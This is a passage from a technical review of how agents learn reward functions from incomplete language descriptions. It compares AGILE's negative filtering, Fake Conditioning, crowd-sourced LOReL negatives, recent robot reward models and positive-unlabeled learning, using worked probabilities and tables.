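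Li and Silver (2023), in *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning*, come closer to what an autotelic agent would need. Their simulated robot acts, then asks an expert questions such as "Is On(block1, block2) true?" Several neural networks estimate the probability that the answer is yes, and the robot asks unless their average is below roughly 1% or above roughly 99%. It also plans actions that lead to informative questions, such as placing a block so that it only partly covers a target. The method outperformed six alternatives across three environments, with an expert who never made mistakes.

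This rule would catch the earlier case of "grasp any living_thing", where wrong labels pulled the estimate down to 0.42. It might not help an agent that also kept closed-world labelling. If the partner never mentions grasps of small objects, the reward function could classify them as failures with such high confidence that the agent never asks about them.

Singh and colleagues used a different rule, asking a person about the states that the classifier rated most likely to be successes. They found that asking about uncertain states worked less well, because their main concern was false positives. Their robot asked between 25 and 75 questions per task and succeeded in all ten test trials on each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth and shelving a book. Without questions, the same method succeeded in 0%, 100% and 60% of trials, respectively. But this rule is poorly suited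 to finding missed rewards, since the person may never be asked about a success that the classifier rates as unlikely.

To find missed rewards, the agent would have to ask about some of its own zeros. If one in ten zeros for a goal is wrong, 30 randomly chosen questions have a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong zero. If only one in 200 is wrong, the chance drops to 14%, and asking 30 questions for each of 192 goals would take 5,760 questions. The agent would need to be more selective, perhaps starting with sentences that the partner has used before but rarely repeats. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested a related idea by aiming questions at parts of a task that a person's teaching had left unclear. In simulation, this beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when questions were few. However, the answers were preferences rather than a yes or no.

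Well-chosen yes-or-no questions can be efficient. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) studies a program that learns a rule about sequences of events, such as "every pickup is followed by a delivery before the next pickup". The program finds two rules that fit all the answers so far, constructs a sequence on which they disagree, and asks whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one rule. When the program compared all the remaining rules, it identified all 36 target rules with fewer than seven questions on average, after ten initial examples.

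An agent in Playground could do something similar. If it doesn't know whether "living_thing" means only animals or also includes plants, it could grasp a rose and ask. It would probably need more questions than Roy and Huang report, because their program can rule out candidates from an explicit list, which a neural network doesn't have. Their simulated teacher also answered every question correctly.

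Today's vision-language models would be less reliable partners. *FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen models on 2,197 robot attempts, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. *VLAW* (2026) found that its model answered "yes" too readily, and therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. When asked directly whether attempts had succeeded, the model had accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes. A stricter threshold reduces the number of failures accepted, but it can't recover the rejected successes and may add to them.

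## AGILE: removing the likeliest successes from the failure examples

An agent that isn't told which goals it failed to achieve can still try to remove successes from the examples it has assumed are failures. AGILE, the system from Bahdanau and colleagues, does this before training its reward function, by discarding the assumed failures that the reward function itself rates as most likely to be successes.

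AGILE stands for "adversarial goal-induced learning from examples". Like ACTRCE, it is not an autotelic agent, because the environment assigns the instructions. It also has no partner who describes episodes. Its wrong labels come from the agent's own successes being counted as failures, so the experiments show how well the rule handles those. We can only infer whether the rule would also catch a partner's omissions, though experiments on images with missing labels help.

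### Two objectives

AGILE trains its policy and its reward function at the same time. For an instruction *c* and a state *s*, the reward function outputs *D*(*c*, *s*), the probability that *s* satisfies *c*. The agent's reward at step *t* is

*r*<sub>t</sub> = 1 if *D*(*c*, *s*<sub>t</sub>) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The policy π maximises the expected value of

Σ γ<sup>t−1</sup> *r*<sub>t</sub> + α*H*(π).

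The researchers set the factor γ to 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. *H*(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and α determines how much the agent gains from that randomness. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, except that the rewards come from a classifier.

The reward function minimises

E<sub>(c,s)∼B</sub>[−log(1 − *D*(*c*, *s*))] + E<sub>(c,g)∼G</sub>[−log *D*(*c*, *g*)].

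Here *B* is a buffer of 100,000 recent pairs from the agent's own episodes, which serve as the failures, and *G* is the fixed dataset of instructions and goal states *g*, which serve as the successes.

### Why the labels get worse

As the agent improves, more of the buffer consists of successes. Bahdanau and colleagues argue that this makes the reward function less accurate, which makes the policy worse.

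The share of wrong labels depends on how quickly the agent succeeds as well as how often. Each episode lasts 30 steps, and every state goes into the buffer. Suppose the agent carries out an instruction in eight steps and does nothing to undo it afterwards. The remaining 22 states all satisfy the instruction, so 73% of the episode's labels are wrong. The agent collects a reward at each of those steps, which encourages it to finish sooner and so produces more wrong labels.

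Let *u* be the share of the buffer that consists of successes. If the agent's successes look exactly like those in the dataset, the best estimate the reward function can give a success is 1 / (1 + *u*). This is about 0.63 when 60% of the buffer is successes, and it falls to the threshold of 0.5 only when the whole buffer is successes. In theory, the agent should therefore keep getting its rewards, though by a smaller margin as *u* grows.

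But an agent tends to succeed in the same way repeatedly. Suppose it nearly always builds an arrangement in the same corner, so that this kind of success is twice as common among its own successes as in the dataset. The estimate for it becomes 1 / (1 + 2*u*), or about 0.45 with 60% successes, and the agent misses the reward. This calculation is only an illustration, but it may help explain why using the whole buffer clearly stopped the reward function from learning properly in Bahdanau and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

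### The filter

To fix this, they rank the pairs from the buffer by *D*(*c*, *s*), discard the highest-scoring ones, and train on only the lowest ρ percent as failures. They call ρ the "anticipated negative rate". The agent filters each batch separately when it draws from the buffer, so a pair discarded from one batch can still serve as a failure in a later one.

Suppose the agent ranks 1,000 pairs, 600 of which are successes, and ranks them perfectly, with every success above every failure. At ρ = 25%, the agent discards the top 750 pairs, which include all 600 successes and 150 real failures, so the remaining 250 labels are all correct. At ρ = 75%, it discards only 250 pairs, all successes. The other 350 successes stay in, so 47% of the 750 failure examples are wrong. The table adds an earlier and a later stage of training, again with perfect ranking.

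| Successes among 1,000 pairs | Wrong labels at ρ = 25% | Wrong labels at ρ = 75% | Real failures discarded at ρ = 25% | Real failures discarded at ρ = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 750 | 650 | 150 |
| 600 | 0 of 250 | 350 of 750 | 150 | 0 |
| 900 | 150 of 250 | 650 of 750 | 0 | 0 |

The rule produces no wrong labels when it discards every success. With perfect ranking, this requires ρ to be no larger than 1 − *u*, the true share of failures. A smaller ρ also allows for some ranking errors. In the middle row at ρ = 25%, up to 150 failures could score higher than the lowest-scoring success without causing any wrong labels.

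The drawback of a small ρ is clearest in the top row, where the agent discards the 650 real failures that most resemble successes. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that too small a value may remove the most informative negative examples, and they recommend tuning ρ for each task. Tuning is easier for researchers who have a true test of success than for an autotelic agent, which has only its own reward function. The positive-unlabeled method of Xu and Denil needs a similar parameter, the class prior.

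### Results in GridLU

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in GridLU, a small grid world where the agent walks around and moves coloured blocks. The main task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The researchers wrote a true test of success for this task but never used it to reward AGILE's policy. They ran every experiment five times.

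With ρ = 25%, the agent reached a 99.5% success rate, compared with 99.9% for an agent that received the true rewards and also practised predicting them. Larger values of ρ gave a faster start, but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps, while it stayed stable at 25%. The table suggests that this is because a large ρ mostly gives the reward function more real failures to learn from early on, when there are few successes to remove, but later leaves successes among the failure examples. A value of 25% is safe when up to 75% of the examples are successes, which would just cover the agent that finishes in eight steps, but the experiments don't confirm that this is why it worked best.

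For the larger values, the researchers show curves rather than final scores. In an appendix, they plot the reward function's two kinds of error over training, but in the text they mention only the 25% and 100% settings.

Surprisingly, missed rewards stayed below 3% of rewards throughout training. False positives were much more common, at 20–50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ, and they kept increasing when ρ was too large. Incorrect "not achieved" labels therefore seem to have caused harm mainly through undeserved rewards.

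Żołna and colleagues, who describe AGILE's filter as a heuristic, offer a possible explanation. If the classifier relies on quirks of the expert's examples, a failed state that shares those quirks might earn a reward. A partner's examples lack these quirks, so the same wrong labels might cause more missed rewards and fewer false positives. The 3% figure may also understate how often the reward function misses successes. If the total includes the zeros for real failures, a reward function could miss most of the early successes and still stay below 3%, because successes are rare at that stage.

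The researchers also tried freezing the reward function once it was trained. They made red squares immovable, which cut the agent's success rate on instructions about them from 98% to 52%. Training the agent further with the frozen reward function raised the rate to 69.3%. Freezing the reward function prevents further damage from wrong labels, but an autotelic agent that keeps hearing new goals can't freeze it for long.

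### Would the filter catch what a partner leaves out?

To adapt the rule, an agent would rank the known goals that its partner didn't mention and discard the highest-scoring ones. Most of these goals really are failures, so the agent would need to keep a much larger share ρ of them than AGILE does. When IMAGINE's agent holds a red cat, at least six of the partner's 192 sentences are true. If the partner states one of them, at least five of the other 191, about 3%, get wrong labels. With perfect ranking, the agent could keep around 97% of its failure examples. At ρ = 25%, it would discard 143 of the 191, probably including near misses such as "grasp green cat", and keep easy ones such as "grow green tree".

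The filter has an advantage here because it needs only a good ranking, not a correct yes or no. In the earlier calculation for "grasp any living_thing", wrong labels lowered the estimate for a real success to 0.42. The agent loses its reward at that estimate, but 0.42 is still far above what an obvious failure should score. The filter could therefore remove these successes from the failure examples, and the estimate would recover.

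About 35% of the supposed failures for "grasp any living_thing" were successes in that example, while a more specific sentence such as "grasp any cat" would have far fewer. If the agent filtered the examples for each sentence separately, it would need a ρ of 65% or less for the first and close to 100% for the second. AGILE ranks the examples for all instructions together, which avoids choosing hundreds of values of ρ but works only if scores are comparable across sentences.

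The rule fails when the reward function gives unmentioned successes a low score. This could happen if the partner almost never uses a sentence, because the network might memorise the few examples it has instead of learning what they have in common. It could also happen if the omissions follow a pattern, as with the partner who mentions only grasps of large objects. The rule would then leave low-scoring grasps of small objects among the failure examples, and further training would lower their scores even more. AGILE's experiments test neither case.

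### Evidence from images with missing labels

Researchers who train image classifiers face nearly the same problem, since people rarely list everything in a picture. In *Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept one randomly chosen correct label per image and treated all the others as negative. This closely resembles a partner who gives one true description per episode while the agent uses closed-world labelling.

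Their filter ignores the negative labels with the largest loss, which are the ones furthest from the classifier's predictions. It ignores none in the first pass through the data and a slightly larger share in each later pass. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this raised mean average precision from 64.1 to 71.0. Mean average precision measures how well the classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. Training with every label gave 78.0, so the filter recovered about half of the precision lost to missing labels.

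The classifier learned the correct negatives first and memorised the wrong ones later. On COCO, about 83% of the wrong labels had their highest loss after the first pass, compared with 17% of the correct negatives. The filter's choices became less accurate in later passes. An autotelic agent that reuses old episodes for a long time might have the same problem. It might do better to start with ρ at 100% and lower it gradually, which would also suit an agent whose successes become more common.

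These results are more encouraging for random omissions than for habitual ones. Kim and colleagues also used the OpenImages dataset, where real annotators had filled in fewer than 1% of the labels. Ignoring large losses improved the score by 0.7 points for the fifth of categories with the most annotated images and by 0.3 for the fifth with the fewest. A variant that temporarily changed the suspect labels to positive gained about 0.6 in both groups, so the difference is only weak evidence that filtering neglects rarely mentioned categories.

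Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found a clearer imbalance in *Learning in Imperfect Environment*. Their system turned a missing label into a positive one when the classifier was confident enough, but most of the labels it recovered belonged to common categories, so they had to give rare categories extra weight. Those rare categories had few training images, whereas "living_thing" may be true very often but go unmentioned. *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (2021) identifies categories that are frequent in the images but seldom annotated as the case where treating missing labels as negative can do serious harm.

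A filter that relies on the classifier's own scores also needs a classifier that is already reasonably good. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a reward model's confidence to correct labels on individual reasoning steps, but only after another method has removed many of the wrong labels. The reasoning is that when few labels are wrong, a strong disagreement between model and label is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction. For a sentence that the partner nearly always omits, a bad prediction could be the more likely cause.

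A different model could do the scoring. This is common in document search, where choosing failure examples that closely resemble a correct answer also brings in more passages that are correct but unlabelled. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, describes systems that remove these passages with a slower, more accurate model or a large language model. The survey rates filtering with a language model as the most powerful option but notes that it takes an enormous amount of computation. For an autotelic agent, a separate model would help with a partner's habitual omissions only if it had learned the words from someone other than that partner.

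## Fake Conditioning: measuring the harm and building safer negatives

AGILE's filter estimates which supposed failures are really successes, using the same reward function it is meant to protect. Żołna and colleagues avoided the need for this estimate by building failure examples that were unlikely to be successes. They also measured the harm done by wrong labels with a comparison that removes only those labels.

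### Adversarial imitation in BabyAI

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations instead of on rewards. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's next action. The network's small mistakes tend to accumulate because they lead to situations the demonstrations don't cover.

Adversarial imitation learning adds the classifier described earlier, which rewards the agent for resembling the expert. In the version that Żołna and colleagues used as their baseline, the classifier also takes the instruction as input. It minimises AGILE's loss, with whole episodes in place of single states and demonstrations in place of the dataset of goal states. At the end of an episode τ with instruction *c*, the agent's reward is −log(1 − *D*(*c*, τ)). There is no threshold, so the agent never strictly misses a reward, but the reward for a success can be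 much smaller than it should be. That reward is about 3.0 when the classifier outputs 0.95 and 0.7 when it outputs 0.5.

The experiments took place in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. In GoToLocal, the agent must go to an object of a given colour, such as a yellow key. In PickupLoc, it must pick up an object, and the instruction can also include where the object was at the start, as in "pick up a box in front of you". In PutNextLocal, it must put one object next to another. The final view doesn't show which of the two the agent moved, so the classifier needs a memory of the whole episode.

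### Oracle Filtering

Oracle Filtering uses the simulator's true reward to find the agent's successful episodes and removes them from the classifier's failure examples. The policy never receives the true reward, so any improvement must come from the cleaner failure examples.

The researchers considered a task solved when the success rate exceeded 99%. Behavioural cloning needed 125,000 demonstrations to solve GoToLocal and 250,000 to solve PutNextLocal. The researchers then repeated the experiments with an eighth and a sixty-fourth of those numbers. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The last row shows Fake Conditioning with a "Done Detector", the remedy they proposed.

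| Method | GoToLocal, 1/64 | GoToLocal, 1/8 | GoToLocal, all | PutNextLocal, 1/64 | PutNextLocal, 1/8 | PutNextLocal, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3 | 90.8 | 99.9 | 26.8 | 77.9 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial imitation | 52.3 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 26.9 | 80.8 | 94.9 |
| With Oracle Filtering | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 66.7 | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| With Fake Conditioning and Done Detector | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

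On GoToLocal with about 2,000 demonstrations, removing the wrong labels raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5%. With all 125,000 demonstrations, it raised the rate by only one percentage point. Wrong labels seem to do the most harm when the classifier has few positive examples, probably because it can then easily memorise the quirks of those examples. An agent whose partner says little would also have few positive examples, although they would come from its own episodes rather than from demonstrations.

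The effect on PutNextLocal is also large, from 26.9% to 66.7% at the smallest budget. But the filtered agent never solved this task, even with every demonstration, so wrong labels were only part of the problem. One possible reason is that most of the remaining failures were clumsy, so the classifier could reject them without using the instruction. It would then reward the agent for neatly putting any object next to any other.

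The same diagnosis would work in Playground, where the programmed partner has access to every true sentence. Researchers could limit it to one sentence per episode and compare two agents, one that treats every unmentioned goal as a failure and one that first excludes the goals that were actually achieved. The difference in recall between their reward functions would measure the harm caused by omissions.

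### Pairing an episode with the wrong instruction

Oracle Filtering can't be a remedy, because an agent with access to the true reward would not need a classifier. Fake Conditioning doesn't require the true reward. The agent keeps a set *S* of known instructions. For each episode τ with instruction *c*, it draws a different instruction at random from *S* and stores the episode as a failure on this fake instruction. An agent that has just walked to the yellow key has probably not also reached the red ball, so the label is very likely to be correct.

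Fake Conditioning has two versions, which differ in their negative examples. "Agent FC" pairs the agent's own episodes with fake instructions, and "Expert FC" does the same with the expert's. In both, the positive examples are the expert's episodes with their original instructions. The classifier no longer trains on the agent's episodes with their original instructions, the pairing that caused the trouble.

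Żołna and colleagues saw two risks in this. First, the classifier never trains on the agent's real attempts, so it may misclassify them, and the agent could learn to exploit its errors. Second, a fake instruction may be too easy to spot. If it names an object that isn't in the room, the classifier can reject the pair from the first frame, whatever the agent does afterwards.

They therefore added a second classifier, the Done Detector, which learns to tell complete demonstrations from ones cut short, each paired with its original instruction. An expert's episode ends as soon as the task is done, so no shortened demonstration can be a success. The agent's reward is the average of the two classifiers' rewards. The next table shows what each part contributed on PutNextLocal.

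| Failure examples | 1/64 of the demonstrations | 1/8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent FC | 91.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Agent FC and Done Detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Expert FC | 91.0 | 97.9 | 53.1 |
| Expert FC and Done Detector | 96.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Fake instructions alone account for most of the improvement. The exception is Expert FC with all the demonstrations, where the success rate fell to 53.1%, compared with 94.9% for the uncorrected baseline. The researchers suspect that the agent exploited a classifier trained only on expert behavior. It is unclear why this happened with the most demonstrations, but one or two bad runs might explain it, since each setting had only three. The success rate recovered when the Done Detector was added.

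Another addition, "Blank Conditioning", worked less well. It trains an extra classifier to tell the agent from the expert without reading the instruction, which should keep the agent's behaviour close to the demonstrations. But it also counts the agent's successes as failures again, which was the original problem. On PutNextLocal with the smallest budget, it lowered Agent FC's success rate from 91.4% to 59.4%.

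The method swaps instructions, so it needs more than one. To handle a task with a single instruction, "go to the red ball", the researchers trained an agent on all of GoToLocal and tested it on that instruction alone. With the smallest budget, it succeeded 98.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for adversarial imitation trained only on red balls. An autotelic agent would normally have many goals to draw from.

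It also needs instructions that rarely overlap. That is a safe assumption in GoToLocal, where each instruction names one colour and one type of object. It is less safe in PickupLoc, where the same box can be red and in front of the agent. Expert FC never exceeded 97.4% on PickupLoc with any combination of extra classifiers, but Agent FC reached 99.5%, so overlap can't have been a serious obstacle there. Playground's sentences overlap much more.

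### The red cat with one random negative

Fake Conditioning is easy to adapt to a partner's descriptions. The agent stores an episode as a success for the described sentence, then stores the same episode as a failure for one other sentence drawn at random from its list. This resembles Expert FC but should avoid its main weakness, because the agent's own episodes show the kind of behaviour that the reward function will have to evaluate.

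Suppose the agent is holding the red cat and the partner states one of the five true *grasp* sentences, chosen at random. The mention rate of "grasp any cat" is then 1/5, and the agent knows 192 sentences. The probability that this goal gets a correct positive label is 0.2. To get a false negative label, it must go unmentioned, which has a probability of 0.8, and the agent must then draw it from the 191 other sentences:

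0.8 × 1/191 ≈ 0.004.

Correct labels for "grasp any cat" therefore outnumber wrong ones by about 48 to 1 in such states. A classifier that can't tell mentioned grasps from unmentioned ones would estimate 0.2 / 0.204, or about 0.98, and the agent would get its reward. With closed-world labelling the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so the estimate is 0.2 and the agent misses the reward. The agent could also draw several negatives per episode:

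| Random negatives per episode | Probability of a false negative label | Estimate for a held cat | Failure examples per sentence in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.98 | about 50 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.83 | about 520 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.49 | about 2,600 |
| 191 (closed-world labelling) | 0.80 | 0.20 | about 10,000 |

Drawing at random helps only by giving the agent fewer failures for each success. It doesn't make any single failure example more reliable. Four of the 191 unmentioned sentences in this episode are true, so each one drawn has about a 2% chance of being true, however many the agent draws. An agent would lose the benefit if it later adjusted its training batches so that each sentence had a fixed share of successes, as IMAGINE does.

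Without that adjustment, the protection doesn't fade as the agent improves. Mentioned successes and wrongly drawn ones become more common at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant. In the earlier "grasp any living_thing" example, with a mention rate of one in six, the estimate fell to 0.42 once the agent was good at grasping, but with one random negative per episode it would be about 0.97 at any stage.

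The method can still fail if the partner omits true goals often enough. The estimate falls below 0.5 when the partner mentions a true goal less than once in 192 times, which is about how often a random draw would pick it. At one mention in 500, the estimate is 0.28.

The other problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that each sentence gets only about 50 failure examples in 10,000 episodes. Most of these are easy, because a random sentence will usually name something that isn't in the scene. For a sentence about a cat, the reward function could get nearly all of them right by checking whether the scene contains a cat, without using the state of the gripper. It would then reward the agent for standing near a cat.

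The Done Detector addresses this in BabyAI, but it relies on the expert stopping as soon as the task is done. Playground's agent may grasp the cat early and hold it until the end, so an episode cut off midway could already be a success. The initial state, before the agent has touched anything, would be a safer negative for *grasp* and *grow* sentences. It would at least teach the reward function that the cat's presence isn't enough.

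### When one changed word leaves the sentence true

Changing one word of the partner's sentence would give the agent harder negatives, but these near misses carry the risk mentioned earlier, that the new sentence is still true. These are some one-word changes to "grasp red cat", for an episode in which the agent holds the cat and nothing has grown:

| Change | New sentence | True of the episode? |
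|---|---|---|
| red → green | grasp green cat | no |
| red → any | grasp any cat | **yes** |
| cat → lion | grasp red lion | no |
| cat → living_thing | grasp red living_thing | **yes** |
| grasp → grow | grow red cat | no |

Sentences that share words often describe the same events, so negatives chosen for their similarity to a true sentence are more likely to be true as well. If Playground's colours are red, green and blue, the colour word in "grasp red cat" can be replaced with "green", "blue" or "any", and "grasp any cat" is also true. Choosing among these three at random gives a 33% risk of a wrong label, about sixteen times the 2% risk for a random draw from all sentences.

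How much this matters depends on the partner's habits. Suppose the partner says "grasp red cat" in 80% of these episodes and "grasp any cat" in 5%, and the agent creates its one negative by changing the colour word at random. "Grasp any cat" then gets a correct positive label with probability 0.05 and a wrong negative one with probability 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. The estimated probability that a held cat satisfies "grasp any cat" is therefore 0.16, compared with 0.91 if the negative were a random sentence from the whole list. Hard negatives do the most harm when the partner prefers specific descriptions, because changing one word in nearly any specific description can produce a more general one that is also true.

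Replacing "red" only with another colour would avoid the problem, but the agent would first have to know that "any" is not a colour. IMAGINE's rule for imagining goals would not help, because it would treat "red" and "any" as interchangeable.

*CounterAlign* deals with this by accepting only replacement instructions that are similar enough to the original to be informative, but not so similar that they may describe the same behaviour. Wording alone couldn't make this distinction in Playground, since "grasp green cat" and "grasp any cat" both differ from the original by one word. *CounterAlign* also compares the robot's observations and actions, which might help. When it replaces both the instruction and the action in a pair, it treats the label as unknown rather than assuming failure.

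The gains from its swapped pairs were modest. In a test of sixteen conditions with 100 trials each, adding them as negatives raised the average success rate from about 62% to 63%. Also adding a term that discouraged overconfident outputs raised it to 64%. These figures measure the policy's performance, so they don't show how many of the swapped instructions were true.

### LOReL: negatives from crowd workers' descriptions

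Robotics researchers developed much the same method using human descriptions. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) took 3,000 existing recordings of a robot arm at a desk and asked crowd workers to describe each as a command. They collected 6,000 descriptions, two per recording, with 1,699 different wordings.

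The LOReL system trains a classifier on a sentence and the first and last images of an episode. Positive examples use the sentence a worker wrote for the episode. One kind of negative pairs a sentence with an episode that has a different sentence. The other keeps the correct sentence but reverses the two images, so a drawer that opened appears to close.

Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the first kind "may occasionally yield false negatives", because two different sentences can describe the same task. For example, workers' descriptions include "touch the tabletop" and "touch surface of table". LOReL counts these as different sentences, so an episode with one of them can serve as a failure for the other. Playground's fixed grammar mostly avoids such wrong labels, but a human partner would cause them constantly, even if their descriptions were complete.

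The classifier worked anyway. The robot averaged a 66% success rate across five tasks, with ten trials of each. One reason may be that random negatives lower the score of a real success only modestly. Suppose LOReL uses one mismatched episode for each positive example of "open the drawer", and one in five of those mismatched episodes happens to show a drawer opening. The estimate for a real success is then 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.83. The robot also used the classifier to compare the predicted outcomes of many possible actions, not to check a score against a threshold, so a score that was too low for every success would have changed little.

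Without the reversed images, the average fell to 36%, and the robot never opened the right drawer or moved the stapler. It still reached for a marker or a cabinet as well as before. Reversed pairs teach the classifier what has to happen to an object, whereas mismatched sentences mostly teach it which object is involved. Reversal is usually safe for the same reason the Done Detector is, but it would fail for a sentence such as "touch the tabletop" if the arm touched the table at both the start and the end of the episode.

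### Mismatched instructions in recent robot reward models

Most of the recent reward models for robots estimate progress throughout a video instead of giving a single yes or no. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train their model to output *t*/*T* at frame *t* of a successful video with *T* frames. When they pair an instruction with an unrelated video, the target is zero at every frame. They also play part of a video backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup seems to drop it, and train the model to lower its score.

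The backwards videos helped the model rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.82 with them and 0.56 without. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same comparison for mismatched instructions in their main ablation. Part of their training data contains about 59,000 different task descriptions, so some of the "unrelated" videos may well satisfy the instruction they were paired with. A person also watched the robot's training and gave it a bonus for each success, which provided some protection against missed rewards that an autotelic agent would lack.

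*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea with more than a million robot and human videos. It pairs one video with another's instruction and labels the pair as zero progress, requiring only that the two videos' instructions differ. *RynnValue* (2026) swaps the instruction in 10% of its training samples and teaches the model to answer that the video neither matches the instruction nor succeeds. With such varied data, a randomly swapped instruction will usually be wrong for the video, as intended.

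A stricter rule can make this nearly certain. *Leap-VLA* (2026), which trains a policy rather than a reward function, keeps a swapped instruction only if the simulator's list of objects confirms that at least one object it names is missing from the scene. The robot's correct response is then to do nothing. For a reward function, these would be exactly the negatives that Żołna and colleagues warned about, because one look at the scene is enough to reject them.

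Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, show how much harm a reward function can do when it doesn't check which object the robot handled. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer to supply the reward. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9. When the simulator's true measure of completion supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

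Robometer's overall accuracy had hidden the problem. When comparing a random success with a random failure from the untrained policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. This fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues point out that most failures make little progress, so a model can look accurate by recognising those. They did not investigate how Robometer's training negatives contributed, but randomly swapped instructions probably seldom specify the same action on a neighbouring object, which is the distinction the drawer task requires.

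Lee and colleagues tried to supply such near misses for *RoboReward*. One model describes a successful video in detail, and a language model then writes new instructions that the robot in the video carried out only partly or not at all. For a robot that put a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" counts as partial progress, and "clean the pot on the stove" as none. A check then rejects examples whose score doesn't fit the video. They say this process is too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so they use it once to create training data for a faster model.

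This check is the closest equivalent in these systems to the knowledge that "any" is not a colour. A competent model would detect that a robot holding a red cat has also grasped a cat, and would reject the second sentence as a negative. The five-point scale also helps, because a near miss doesn't have to count as a complete failure. The researchers say they can't guarantee perfect labels, but they discard ambiguous examples and mix in real failures scored by people.

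On a real robot, the trained model's rewards raised the success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, the robot reached 75% and 90%. The near misses did not solve the wrong-object problem, though. Liang and colleagues report that *RoboReward* often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, and in Luo and colleagues' drawer task it increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points.

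These results all concern undeserved rewards. There is much less evidence about missed rewards, partly because the usual tests rely on the same assumption as the training data. Researchers often score every video against every instruction in a set and treat any pair that didn't originally belong together as wrong. If a video happens to satisfy a second instruction, a reward function scores worse for correctly rewarding that pair than for withholding the reward.

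Such tests can also disagree, and two teams each found that their own method did better. Liang and colleagues found that Robometer separated matched from mismatched pairs better than its rivals. *TOPReward* (2026) reports the opposite on other tasks, where its method gave 42% of its total score to the correct pairs and Robometer gave 15%. TOPReward takes its reward from the probability an existing vision-language model assigns to the answer that the robot has completed the task, so it needs no training on mismatched pairs.

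People can check the labels instead. For *RoboReward*'s test set, Lee and colleagues had a person confirm that each score fitted the video and instruction, and discarded the examples that failed. This removes swapped instructions that happen to match the video. To measure missed rewards, researchers would need to keep those examples, correct their labels, and count how often the reward function gives them a low score.

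## PURL: treating unconfirmed successes as unlabeled

AGILE's filter and Fake Conditioning both look for examples that the agent can safely call failures, but positive-unlabeled learning doesn't need any. It treats the partner's mentions as confirmed successes, leaves everything else unlabeled, and adjusts the threshold or the loss to allow for successes in the unlabeled data. Xu and Denil used it to train reward functions in a system called PURL (positive-unlabeled reward learning).

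The adjustment requires either the mention rate or the class prior (the share of true positives in the unlabeled data). It also assumes that the partner's omissions are random.

### Why a perfect classifier may never give a reward

The basic result comes from *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008). Its example is a database that lists proteins of a certain kind but none that fail to qualify. A classifier trained on that database is in the same position as an agent whose partner only mentions successes.

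For a single goal, let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the agent has achieved it in state *s*. This can lie between 0 and 1 if the agent's observations don't settle the matter, for instance because the gripper is out of view. Let *c* be the mention rate (*m* in the earlier formulas), and suppose it is the same in every state where the agent succeeds. Elkan and Noto call this assumption "selected completely at random". An accurate partner never mentions a goal that the agent did not achieve, so the probability of a mention in state *s* is

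*c* · *p*(*s*).

With closed-world labelling, the classifier learns to predict mentions. If it fits perfectly, its output is *c* · *p*(*s*), which can't exceed the mention rate *c*. When *c* is below 0.5, the output never reaches the 0.5 threshold, so the agent gets no reward for this goal in any state. More data won't help, because the classifier already predicts mentions as well as possible.

To correct this, the agent can divide the classifier's output by *c* or, equivalently, lower the threshold from 0.5 to *c*/2. In the earlier example of red objects, the partner mentioned one grasp in five, and the classifier output 0.2 for every grasp. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent would get its reward for all of them.

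### What balancing the examples changes

This result applies to a classifier that trains on mentions and omissions in their natural proportions. Many systems rebalance them, which changes the rule. Suppose the agent gives all the mentions together the same weight as all the omissions together, and let *η* be the share of all episodes in which it achieves the goal. Mentions make up a share *cη* of the episodes, so the classifier's output is above 0.5 when

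*c* · *p*(*s*) / (*cη*) > (1 − *c* · *p*(*s*)) / (1 − *cη*).

Multiplying this out, the terms containing *c* cancel, which leaves

*p*(*s*) > *η*.

A balanced classifier therefore rewards any state in which success is more likely than average, no matter how often the partner speaks. The table compares the rules for a goal that the agent achieves in 10% of episodes and the partner mentions one time in five.

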